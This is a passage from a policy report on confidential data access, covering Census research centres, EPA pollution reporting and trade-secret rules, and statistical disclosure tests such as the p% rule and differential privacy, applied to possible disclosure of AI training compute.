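A university with 100 such economists would publish about 14.9 papers a year in leading journals, up from about 12.6. Papers using the confidential data would rise from one every two years to about one a year. Government reports and other policy documents also cited the economists' work more often. The gains appeared gradually over several years, as expected given how long economics papers take to publish.

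One objection is that a university that gets a centre may be investing in economics anyway. But nine people who had used or run the centres told the researchers that the timing often depended on accidents, such as a change of university leadership. The National Science Foundation also wanted the centres spread across the country, so Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

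Nagaraj and Tranchero found that theoretical economists, who have little use for the data, showed no gain when a centre opened at their university. Empirical economists at nearby universities that did not host the centre did gain. Universities with a new centre did not hire more economists or attract more star economists, so the results do not seem to come from productive people moving there.

The effect is still surprisingly large. At the university with 100 economists, access produces about 0.6 more papers a year using the confidential data, but 2.3 more papers a year in leading journals. Even if every additional paper using the confidential data appeared in a leading journal, those papers would account for only about a quarter of the gain. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the data, the effects fell by only 21 to 25%.

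They attribute the rest to the influence of colleagues who used the data, which led economists near a centre to take up related topics and adopt similar methods. The gains were limited to people who cited such research or whose departments contained users of the data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for direct use. A centre can itself lead people to cite this research, and the most active economists may be the quickest to do so, whether or not the research improves their work.

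The study is the closest available evidence on how much confidentiality limits research, but it doesn't measure that effect directly. It compares economists who had a secure room nearby with others who could still travel to one or work with a co-author who had access. Neither group had public data, which might have helped research much more than a nearby room did. But if the Bureau had promised to publish every answer, companies might have answered less honestly, which would have made the data less useful. The results also come from one discipline and from datasets covering very large numbers of companies and people. Confidential figures from a handful of AI developers might lead to far fewer papers.

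### Is a centre worth its cost?

The network cost more than $7 million a year to maintain as of 2021, excluding set-up costs and rent. Nagaraj and Tranchero put the cost of one centre at up to $185,000 a year and assign 77% of that to economics. They infer from professors' pay that one more paper in a leading journal is worth about $27,000. On these figures, a centre has to produce a little over five additional papers a year to match the economics share of its cost. Producing that many would take about 230 empirical economists with access.

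That is too many for most single universities, but Nagaraj and Tranchero find that four or five universities sharing a centre could justify it. They also estimate that money spent on a centre yields 1.7 to 6.5 times as many publications as the same amount spent on research grants to economists. The calculation leaves out benefits to other disciplines and to the Bureau, as well as the cost of the space and the risk of a leak. A professor's salary is also a crude measure of what a paper is worth to the public.

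### Slow, unequal and hard to replicate

Critics have long called the system costly and cumbersome. In the interviews, researchers said that administrative data from foreign countries often had similar advantages and were easier to get. Some northern European countries let approved researchers connect remotely through secure networks or devices that check their identity biometrically. The Census Bureau responds that Title 13 requires tight control, and it has opened more centres and allowed some remote work. The EIA says the common portal reduces duplicate paperwork. That should help researchers who need data from several agencies much more than those waiting for one agency's security check.

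Access is also unequal. *U.S. Census Data in Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2024) found that use of the data was growing but limited to established researchers from prestigious institutions. Distance is part of the reason, since use falls by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre. Funding can overcome distance, because a professor with a grant can hire an assistant, have them sworn in and send them to the secure room. Users more than about five miles from the host institution were mainly researchers with outside funding.

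The Bureau and the National Science Foundation tried to reduce this inequality by spreading the centres across the country, and less research-intensive universities gained access about as quickly as prestigious ones. Researchers whose university neither has a centre nor shares one must still pay the annual fee. Remote access would help them more than another centre in a distant city.

Results from the centres are hard to replicate because journals cannot publish the data. Anyone who wants to check a finding needs their own approved project and sworn status. The Bureau asks researchers to submit a working paper when they finish, which puts their methods on record, but Nagaraj and Tranchero note that this requirement is hard to enforce. A proposal that only repeats someone else's analysis may also not meet the Bureau's test of benefit, unless the check could reveal a fault in the data.

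## US pollution reporting: publication as the rule

Unlike the census, two American pollution programmes publish each facility's report and withhold only data that meet legal criteria for confidentiality. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs both. The Toxics Release Inventory began with data for 1987, and the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program began with data for 2010. In 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of the greenhouse-gas programme.

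### Who files with the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, a chemical leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, whose section 313 created the Toxics Release Inventory.

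A facility must file if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. Using more than 10,000 pounds in some other way also meets the last condition. The thresholds are lower for some chemicals that persist in the environment, such as mercury. For each chemical, the facility reports how much it released to air, water and land and how much it sent elsewhere as waste. The programme began with manufacturers and about 300 chemicals. It now also covers industries such as mining and power generation, and lists about 800 chemicals. More than 20,000 facilities file each year.

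The Act requires EPA to put the reports in a computer database that anyone can use. It also names researchers among the people the forms are meant to help, whereas the compute-reporting rules described earlier do not provide for outside research.

### How a company claims a trade secret

Under section 322 of the Act, a company may withhold the specific identity of a chemical but not the amount it released. Suppose a coatings plant releases 12,000 pounds of an unusual solvent and fears that the name would reveal its formula. A dispute over the name would go through these steps:

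1. **Filing.** The company sends EPA one version of the form with the solvent's name and a public version with only a generic description. Both versions show the 12,000 pounds.
2. **Substantiation.** With the form, the company must explain how it has kept the name secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily identify the solvent by reverse engineering.
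3. **Challenge.** Anyone may petition EPA to disclose the name. EPA first decides whether the company's assertions would be sufficient if they were true. If so, the company has 30 days to supply detailed evidence.
4. **Decision.** EPA decides whether the name is a trade secret, and the losing side can go to court. The Act set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous claim.

Even if the company wins, EPA must publish the solvent's health effects, and doctors can obtain the name to treat a patient.

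Companies make such claims on far fewer than 1% of the tens of thousands of forms they file each year. Having to substantiate a claim probably discourages weak ones, and even a successful claim hides very little. An AI developer would more likely want to hide the quantity, which this procedure never protects, so the rarity of claims does not show that developers would accept publication as readily.

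### What researchers did with the open data

EPA released the first reports on 19 June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton examined how the share prices of 436 companies in the data reacted. On the release date, the average company's market value was about $4.1 million lower than its past movement with the stock market predicted. Hamilton also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

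The result suggests that investors learned something from the reports. But all the companies' reports were released on the same day, so other news about heavy industry that day could have affected many of them at once. A fall in share prices also does not show that the companies later polluted less.

In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most on the data's release date. They found that these companies later reduced their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Investor pressure could explain the difference, but so could cheaper opportunities to cut pollution or changes in how the companies estimated their emissions.

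More recent evidence comes from the greenhouse-gas programme. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not, before and after reporting began. Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% at the reporting plants relative to the others. However, companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions to the ones that did not have to report, so part of the reported improvement was not a reduction for the company as a whole. Cheap natural gas was also displacing coal in these years, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of disclosure.

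Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) estimated a 7.9% fall in emissions at manufacturing facilities after the data became public. His evidence suggests that companies used the reports to compare themselves with their peers, which is a benefit in the case of pollution. AI developers would presumably study each other's compute figures just as closely, but they might respond by training larger models.

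### Real and paper reductions

Reported releases of the chemicals on the inventory's original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Part of that decline was real, but the Act lets facilities use reasonable estimates and does not require them to install monitors. A facility can therefore report lower releases just by changing how it estimates them.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. When companies reported large reductions, the measured concentrations did not always fall similarly. They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers, since many natural sets of figures contain far more numbers beginning with 1 than with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests inaccurate reporting but can't prove that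 any particular company lied. The monitor readings are also imperfect evidence, because they include pollution from traffic and from facilities that don't report.

Changes in definitions can be just as misleading. Sodium sulphate, a fairly harmless salt, made up about half of the reported total by weight in 1987, and EPA then removed it from the list. Comparing the unadjusted totals before and after would have shown a huge fall in pollution that never happened. In a 1998 article, Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller traced some of the largest reported reductions in waste to facilities that had reclassified their recycling.

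Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate declines in pollution. A plant might process 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and release 2,000. The next year it processes 24,000 and releases about 1,850, but files nothing because it is now below the threshold. The database shows a fall of 2,000 pounds instead of about 150. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

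A database of training compute could have the same problems. A company could report less compute after reclassifying synthetic data, and a developer whose new model needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP would disappear from a database with a threshold of 10^26. Keeping a company in the database for several years after it falls below the threshold would prevent many of these gaps.

### Sorting greenhouse-gas data by element

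The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program mainly covers facilities that emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but also collects data from suppliers of fuels and industrial gases. Section 114(c) of the Clean Air Act lets companies keep trade secrets confidential, but not "emission data". EPA therefore had to decide which reported items were emission data and which of the others to keep confidential.

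EPA's *Confidentiality Determinations for Data Required Under the Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2011) explains how the agency sorted more than 1,900 data elements into 22 categories. EPA first asked whether a category met the definition of emission data. If not, it asked whether publication would probably cause substantial harm to a company's competitive position. EPA proposed or made a single decision for each of 17 categories. It reviewed the elements in the other five individually because those categories contained both sensitive and harmless items.

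Many companies wanted to claim confidentiality case by case when they filed, arguing that each facility's circumstances were different. EPA replied that more than 10,000 reporting entities could then make several claims each, and that evaluating them would delay publication. Companies had already had 60 days to justify confidentiality during the rulemaking, and the agency saw no reason to expect new evidence later. For a few data elements where circumstances varied widely, it postponed the decision until someone requested the data.

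Other companies supported the categories because they would not have to defend the same secret repeatedly. The approach also helps researchers, who can expect the same elements to be public for every facility. Under case-by-case claims, data might be missing for the companies with the most to hide or the best lawyers.

### The inputs that EPA chose not to collect

A facility that does not measure its emissions directly has to calculate them. If a cement plant makes 1 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and the process releases 0.52 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, the plant reports 520,000 tonnes. EPA wanted the production volume so it could check the calculation, but competitors might want it too.

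In July 2010, EPA proposed to treat such inputs as emission data, which would have made them public. Companies objected that publication would reveal business secrets, and EPA postponed the deadline for reporting the inputs while it investigated. The Federal Register (2013) describes four steps, in which EPA asked whether an input was already public, whether disclosing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm, whether another calculation method could avoid using it, and whether officials could verify the emissions without it.

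The resulting rule, EPA's *Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements, and Confidentiality Determinations* (2014), let companies withhold the sensitive inputs from EPA. Companies instead enter these inputs into an online verification tool, which calculates the emissions and checks the numbers for likely errors. According to the fact sheet, EPA's *Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements, and Final Confidentiality Determinations* (2015), the tool sends EPA a verification summary but does not retain the inputs. Companies must keep records of the inputs for five years. EPA continued to collect the inputs that raised no disclosure concern.

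Because EPA did not collect the sensitive inputs, it never had to settle whether they were emission data. If they were, EPA could not have collected them and kept them secret.

The arrangement protects some inputs much better than others. In the cement example, anyone who knows that the process normally releases about 0.52 tonnes per tonne produced can divide the published emissions by that number to recover the production volume. Inputs are harder to infer where recipes and efficiency differ between plants. The arrangement also limits research, because an agency that does not hold the inputs cannot give researchers restricted access to them, and companies may discard them after five years.

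For six inputs in the oil and gas industry, EPA instead lets companies delay reporting by up to two years in certain situations, because the figures could reveal information about exploratory wells.

### The proposal to end most greenhouse-gas reporting

In September 2025, EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for every industry except oil and gas, and to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers were reporting each year. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) estimates that reporting costs them $303 million a year in total, or about $37,000 each.

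Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA demand information for purposes such as developing standards or finding violations. The agency's main argument now is that most of the greenhouse-gas reports serve no such purpose. It adds that even if it has the authority to require the reports, it doesn't have to use that authority, and that it has not used most of the data to carry out other parts of the Act.

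In a 2008 spending law, Congress directed EPA to create the programme and require reporting in "all sectors of the economy". But the law provided funding for a rule and did not set up a permanent reporting programme of the kind section 313 created for toxic chemicals. EPA's test also ignores the data's value to outside users, and an agency that stops regulating greenhouse gases can easily conclude that it has no use for data about them.

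Some of the companies that must report want the programme to continue. According to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), businesses told EPA that the rule helps them comply with foreign laws and show that American products have low carbon intensity. At least nine state programmes refer to the federal rule, and some could lose their calculation methods if EPA repealed it.

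EPA had not issued a final rule by early November 2026, and it had twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The agency expected to have finished the repeal by then, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). On 8 October, EPA moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027.

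EPA said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and could not get its reporting system ready, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). Two environmental groups sued over the second extension on 22 October. Reports for 2026 are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025. Colorado had relied on EPA's system for its own programme, so it created separate forms to keep collecting data.

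The Toxics Release Inventory is harder to abolish because its statute requires the reports and the public database. EPA could still weaken it. In 2006 it let more facilities use a short form that left out release quantities, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. A compute-reporting programme created under a general power to collect information could be reversed in the same way as the greenhouse-gas programme. The Biden administration's survey of AI developers ended after a new president revoked the order behind it.

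### Applying the method to training compute

EPA's categories for facilities that emit greenhouse gases have rough equivalents in a training run:

| EPA's category | EPA's decision | Rough equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the facility | Public | Names of the company and model |
| Method of calculation | Public | Counting method and what it includes |
| Fixed characteristics of equipment | Decided element by element | Type and number of chips |
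| Raw materials consumed, if not an input to an emission equation | Confidential | Training compute and amount of data |
| Sensitive inputs to an emission equation | Kept by the company | Active parameters, tokens and chip-hours |

Sorting by element would at least make the counting method public, which no company has a strong reason to hide. Researchers could then tell whether two developers' totals were comparable. But EPA's approach does not guarantee publication of the compute figure. The table shows that EPA kept information on raw materials confidential, and compute resembles a raw material more than it resembles emissions.

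A regulator could also copy the verification tool. The developer would enter its parameters, tokens and chip-hours, and the tool would calculate compute by both methods, report the total and flag any large discrepancy. But if the rules for counting compute later changed, nobody outside the company could recalculate the old totals.

Placing the burden of proof on companies would carry over to AI more easily. If 15 developers each contested five items, officials would have only 75 claims to evaluate and could examine each one individually. They could still set common categories in advance and make a company explain why its figure needed an exception, including why it remained sensitive two years after a model's release. That would answer the complaint that companies can invoke trade secrecy under the EU's AI Act with little evidence.

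The comparison between pollution and compute is weakest on the reason for disclosure. A chemical release can directly harm people who live near a plant, and Congress based their right to know on that harm. Using ten times as much compute does not in itself cause ten times as much harm. Compute is only an indirect sign of what a model might be able to do, so the case for publishing it has to rest on research and public oversight. A data centre's electricity and water use is closer to pollution, but the EU keeps even those figures secret for individual facilities.

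## What can be published when only a few companies report

Even if the law keeps each company's compute figure confidential, an agency might publish totals. But when only a few large developers report, a total can reveal nearly as much as the individual reports. Statistical agencies have long had this problem in industries with one or two dominant companies, so they test each total before releasing it. These tests are part of disclosure avoidance, the methods used to prevent published figures from revealing one respondent's data.

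### Three tests for a total

The tests appear in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), written by statisticians from across the US government. An online toolkit has since replaced the report, but sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook, describes the same tests.

Suppose an agency collects the training compute each developer used in a year. All figures are invented and in units of 10^26 FLOP. In one case, five developers report 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4. In another, three report 50, 40 and 5.

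The simplest test is a minimum number of respondents, usually three, which both invented totals meet. A total for one company is that company's figure, and if there are two companies, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

A dominance rule withholds a total if the largest few respondents account for more than a set percentage of it. If one company used 99 of 100 units, publishing the total would nearly reveal that company's figure. With a limit of 75% for the largest company, both invented totals pass again, because the largest company accounts for only about half of each.

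That version of the dominance rule ignores what the second-largest company knows. In the three-developer case, it can subtract its own 40 from the total of 95 and learn that the largest company used at most 55, which is only 10% too high. The p% rule prevents this. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures, the agency withholds T when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the remainder, the amount used by all the other companies together. It is also the second-largest company's error if it takes T − x₂ as its estimate of x₁. With p = 15, the results are:

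| | Five developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 95 |
| Remainder without the two largest | 20 | 5 |
| Limit (15% of the largest) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Second-largest company's upper bound for the largest | 70 | 55 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

A company can still learn about a competitor from a total that passes. In the five-developer case, the second-largest company learns that the largest used at most 70, which it may not have known. Officials decide how much of this disclosure to tolerate when they choose p.

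The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology advises agencies to keep p secret. Suppose readers know that an agency always leaves at least 20% uncertainty on either side of a withheld total. If they can work out from other published figures that the total is between 80 and 120, they know it is exactly 100.

The test also has to allow for people who know several companies' figures, such as an investor or a cloud provider that serves several developers. In the five-developer case, if someone knew the second- and third-largest figures, the remainder would be 10 and the total would still pass. If they also knew the fourth-largest, the remainder would be 4 and the total would fail.

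Companies with the same owner count as one respondent, so a merger can make a total unpublishable. If the developer that reported 30 bought the two that reported 10 and 6, the figures would be 50, 46 and 4. The total would still be 100, but the remainder would fall below the limit.

Companies can agree to the release of a total that would otherwise fail the agency's disclosure test. The agency then tests whether the total protects the companies that have not agreed. In the three-developer case, the largest company's consent would not be enough. It could subtract its own 50 from the total of 95 and learn that the second-largest used at most 45, only 12.5% more than the true figure. The agency would need consent from both companies, and the Texas data-centre audit suggests that they might not give it.

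### Why finer tables fail

A researcher might want to know when in the year developers used the most compute. The five annual figures could break down as follows:

| Developer | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | 19 | 21 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
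| Remainder | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The third quarter fails because A did most of its training then. If the agency withheld only that quarter, anyone could subtract the other three from the annual total and get 35. The agency therefore has to withhold a second quarter that would have passed on its own, which statisticians call secondary suppression. If it chose the first quarter, readers could work out only that the two missing quarters add up to 54, and that combined figure passes the test. They would see the annual total and two quarterly totals, but not the peak.

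Combining categories often preserves more information. Half-year totals of 40 and 60 would both pass and would still show that use rose. But the agency could not also publish the fourth-quarter total of 25, because subtracting it from 60 would reveal the third-quarter total.

A breakdown by purpose causes similar problems. If only A and B used compute to generate synthetic data, each could subtract its own figure from the total for that purpose to get the other's. If one table covered both quarters and purposes, the agency would usually have to withhold at least two figures in every affected row and column, then check that nobody could work them out by combining the sums.

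The size of the year's largest training run cannot be published, because it is always one company's figure. Withholding the company's name would help little if everyone could guess it. Omitting the figure is a serious loss for research, since studies of growth often follow the largest run. The median is also one company's figure when the number of companies is odd. For the five developers, it is 10, the amount C reported.

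Comparing separately published totals can also reveal a single company's figure. Suppose an American agency published a total of 100 for the five developers and the EU published 108 for the same five plus a Chinese company. If both counted compute in the same way, readers could work out that the Chinese company's figure was 8. A late report can have the same effect. If the agency first published a total of 96 without E and then corrected it to 100, readers would know that E reported 4.

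These problems arise even with millions of respondents. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) examines a quarterly American census of jobs and wages that covers more than 10 million workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics from this census. States can also publish their own figures from the same data, and one state's release, combined with the national tables, could reveal confidential data about businesses in another state.

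### What outsiders already know

Under the p% rule, an agency assumes that outsiders know each company's figure only to within 100%, meaning somewhere between zero and twice the true value. Under a variant called the pq rule, the agency can assume that they know more. If outsiders can estimate the smaller companies' figures to within q%, the agency withholds the total when the remainder is less than p/q times the largest figure.

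If analysts can estimate each developer's annual training compute to within 30%, the limit at p = 15 rises from 7.5 to 25, so the five-developer total fails. Developer B could estimate that C, D and E together used between 14 and 26. Subtracting that estimate and its own 30 from the total would show that A used between 44 and 56, a range within 12% of the true figure. The total fails whenever the margin of error in outside estimates is below 37.5%.

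Epoch AI's estimates for single models are much rougher than that, since even a "confident" one could be 200% too high. Its estimates of companies' total compute are firmer, so a published total for all computing, including inference, would be harder to protect than one for training alone. Competitors and chip suppliers probably know more than Epoch AI does. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends that agencies become familiar with the outside databases available to their readers, and Epoch AI's would be an obvious choice.

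Voluntary disclosure weakens the protection further. If C, D and E published their own figures, B could calculate A's exactly. This would matter little at present, because the companies that still publish, such as IBM and Writer, use too little compute to change a total much.

Good outside estimates can also be a reason to publish more. If competitors already know that A used between 43 and 57, they learn almost nothing from a total that narrows the range to between 44 and 56. Webb and colleagues similarly argue that an agency should mainly prevent its statistics from making outsiders' estimates much more precise. Under the pq rule, by contrast, the agency publishes less when outside estimates are better. The rule is safer for an agency that has promised confidentiality, because a company whose figure becomes known is unlikely to care that most of the information came from elsewhere.

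### Adding noise

An agency can add random noise to totals instead of withholding them. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise to add. It requires any published result to be almost as likely whether or not the data include any one respondent. Including a company may change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number called the privacy budget. For a budget of 1, that factor is about 2.7. The Census Bureau already uses differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

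A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes small errors more likely than large ones. The scale of the noise is the most that one company can add to the total, divided by the budget, and it equals the average size of the error. If one company can add at most 50 and the budget is 1, the scale is 50. For a true total of 100, the published figure would then be wrong by more than 50 about 37% of the time and negative about 7% of the time.

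Even this is optimistic, because the agency has to set the maximum contribution without looking at the reports. Setting it equal to the largest report would reveal that report's value, and setting it higher would require more noise.

The agency could reduce the noise in two ways, but neither works well with five companies. Raising the privacy budget to 10 would reduce the scale of the noise to 5, but one company's presence could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak. Keeping the original budget and counting no more than 10 from any company would reduce the scale to 10, but the total before noise would fall from 100 to 40. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) describes the same dilemma for a set of shops in which one employs 1,000 people and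 the others ten or fewer.

One proposal is to give larger respondents a weaker privacy guarantee, set by a published formula, so that less noise has to be added to the total. This might suit employment statistics, but in a compute survey it would give the least protection to the largest developer, whose figure competitors most want.

Webb and colleagues object that agencies would find such unequal guarantees hard to justify, and that standard differential privacy hides whether a business is in the data, which is usually public. They propose setting an interval around each company's true figure and making values within it hard to tell apart. They recommend intervals that grow with the square root of the figure, so a larger company's figure is less certain in absolute terms but more certain in percentage terms.

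For the five developers, such intervals could run from about 37 to 65 for A and from 1 to 9 for E. The agency could take 10, the square root of the total, add noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and square the result. The published total would be between 81 and 121 about two-thirds of the time. Suppose a competitor wanted to know whether A had used 50 or 65 and accepted a 5% risk of choosing 65 when the answer was 50. If A had used 65, the competitor would choose correctly at most 26% of the time.

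That is a much better compromise than Laplace noise with a scale of 50. If the true total quadrupled in a year, the published figures would usually show at least a threefold rise. But Webb and colleagues tested their methods on large datasets of businesses, and the results for five developers are only calculations from their theory.

An older method multiplies each company's report by a secret factor, for example close to 0.9 or 1.1, before adding the reports up. The five-developer total would typically be off by about 6. Seeman and colleagues note that this method has no formal guarantee and can reveal information about large contributors. If A's adjusted figure were published on its own, anyone who knew that the factor was close to 0.9 or 1.1 could estimate the true figure to within about 10%, which is closer than a 15% rule allows.

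### Bands, rounding, indices and delay

An agency could also publish less precise figures, hide the units or wait. The table compares these options for the research questions from the first section:

| Published figure | Growth in compute | Models above a threshold | Algorithmic progress | Claims about one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models in each tenfold band | Only over several years | Yes, if a band starts at the threshold | No | No |
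| Rounded annual total | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Index of the annual total | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exact figure for each model, two years late | Yes, but not recent changes | Yes, for past years | Yes, for older models | Yes, for older models |

Counts of models by compute band would be the most useful to legislators. If one band started at 10^26 FLOP, they would know exactly how many reported models a threshold there would cover. American agencies generally don't treat counts of businesses as sensitive. British practice is stricter. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) tells agencies to withhold the exact number of respondents if it is below five.

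Tenfold bands are too wide for most other research. At the current growth rate of four to five times a year, the largest run would take about a year and a half to move up one band, so a slowdown could go unnoticed for a long time. The bands would also be almost useless for studying algorithmic progress, even if the agency named the model in each one. If an earlier model were in the band from 10^25 to 10^26 and an equally capable later one were in the band below, the gain in efficiency could be anything from almost none to a hundredfold.

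Rounding is less reliable than it looks, because how well it hides a company's figure depends on where the true total falls within the rounding range. Suppose the agency rounds to the nearest 20. The three-developer total of 95 becomes 100, and readers know only that it is between 90 and 110. The second-largest company can subtract its own 40 from 110 and conclude that the largest used at most 70, well above the true 50. If the largest had instead used 64, the total would have been 109, which also rounds to 100, and the same upper limit of 70 would have been only 9% too high.

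An index shows how the total grew without revealing the total itself. If the three-developer total rose from 95 to 400, the agency could publish 100 for the first year and 421 for the second. The second-largest company could not subtract its own figure, because it would not know the total in FLOP. But a reliable total for any one year would let readers convert the whole series to FLOP. An index also approximately reveals a company's growth rate if that company accounts for nearly all of the total.

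An index of the compute used in the largest run would show growth in training compute most directly. It would also reveal the exact ratio between two runs, so if one developer published the compute for its run, anyone could calculate the compute for the other.

Studies of algorithmic progress need exact figures for single models, and of these options only delayed release provides them. If a company's compute grows as fast as the largest runs have, it would be using 16 to 25 times as much after two years, and the old figure would be of little use to competitors. But the p% rule makes no exception for old data, so the agency would need either a law permitting release or the companies' consent.

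Publishing delayed figures would also make current totals harder to protect. Competitors could multiply the two-year-old figures for C, D and E by the industry's growth rate and perhaps estimate the current ones to within 37.5%, the margin at which the five-developer total fails. An agency that wanted to publish both delayed figures and current totals would have to test them together.

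## Ways to collect compute data and let researchers use it

Most proposals for compute reporting end with officials receiving the figures. A government that wanted researchers to use them could publish each model's figure, either immediately or after a delay. It could instead keep the figures confidential but give approved researchers access through a statistical agency or a regulator. It could also have an independent auditor examine the records and publish only the conclusions.

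### Five designs compared

| Design | Who collects | What | Who sees single figures | What the public gets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Regulator | Total compute and counting method | Everyone | Each figure, on the model's release | Regulator, and anyone with an independent estimate |
| Delayed publication | Regulator | Itemised compute | Officials, then everyone | Each figure, two years later | Regulator, then outsiders |
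| Statistical agency with a secure centre | Agency without enforcement duties | Itemised compute, chips and cost | Sworn staff and approved researchers | Yearly totals that pass disclosure tests, and research results | Agency, by comparing answers with its other surveys |
| Regulator with vetted researchers | Regulator | Whatever an approved project needs | Officials and vetted researchers | Research results, when a project ends | Regulator and researchers |
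| Independent auditor | Auditor | Any record that bears on a claim | Auditor | Conclusions, after each audit | Auditor, from the original records |

Suppose a developer announces that training its new model used a tenth of the compute of a rival's model. With published figures, a researcher can check this by dividing one number by the other. A statistical agency could let the researcher do the same calculation in its secure centre, but it could not release the answer, because either company could use the ratio to work out the other's figure. A regulator could release the answer only if the law allowed it to publish findings about named companies. An auditor with access to both companies could confirm the claim without revealing either figure.

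An auditor's conclusions are almost useless for studies of growth or algorithmic progress, which need figures for many models. Secure access suits these studies better, but an agency might have to withhold many of the results because there are so few developers.

### Who proposes what

The 2024 proposals were mainly about informing governments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorted information by recipient. Developers would describe their current and upcoming training runs, including compute, only to governments. They would share information about risks and safeguards more widely, with independent experts and any other developer that contributed reports. Under this plan, an outside expert could learn that a model had dangerous abilities but not how much compute was used to train it. Two authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the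 lead author did the work there, so the plan may reflect what a developer would accept.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies notify the government before their largest training runs and that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an international version. Before renting large amounts of compute to a developer, cloud companies would confirm that the developer had notified the authorities.

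The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE, 2026) urged statistical agencies to start "satellite accounts" to measure the AI industry. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that such accounts measure an activity that spans several industries, such as tourism. Arora (2026), director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised to publish experimental statistics in 2026 on the size of the American AI economy, including data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use.

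In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag comes closest to proposing that developers share data with a statistical agency. He wants AI companies to sign agreements that let agencies match lists of businesses that buy AI services to the agencies' confidential records. That would show what happens to companies that use AI, but not how much compute developers use to train it. He also reports that the Census Bureau planned to ask businesses about their spending on AI technologies in a 2025 survey. An agency could add a question on training compute to such a survey, but none of these economists proposes it. Official economists still use outside data on AI hardware. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) charted the cost of AI chips with figures from Epoch AI.

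### Testing the case for confidentiality

The case for keeping compute figures secret rests on three premises:

- Publication helps rivals.
- Publication helps hostile states.
- Publication makes companies less candid with the government.

Rivals could learn from the compute figure for a new model. They could use it to estimate the size of the dataset and how much compute a given level of ability requires. If a company matched the best models with a third of their compute, rivals could infer from its figure that a more efficient method existed, though not what the method was, and search for it with more confidence.

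But disclosure that hurts a company does not necessarily hurt the public. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may hesitate to report if their competitors don't. A mandatory rule removes much of that problem, because every covered company discloses its own figure and sees the others'. The exchange is still uneven, since the most efficient developer reveals the most and a company outside the law's reach sees everyone's figures without disclosing its own.

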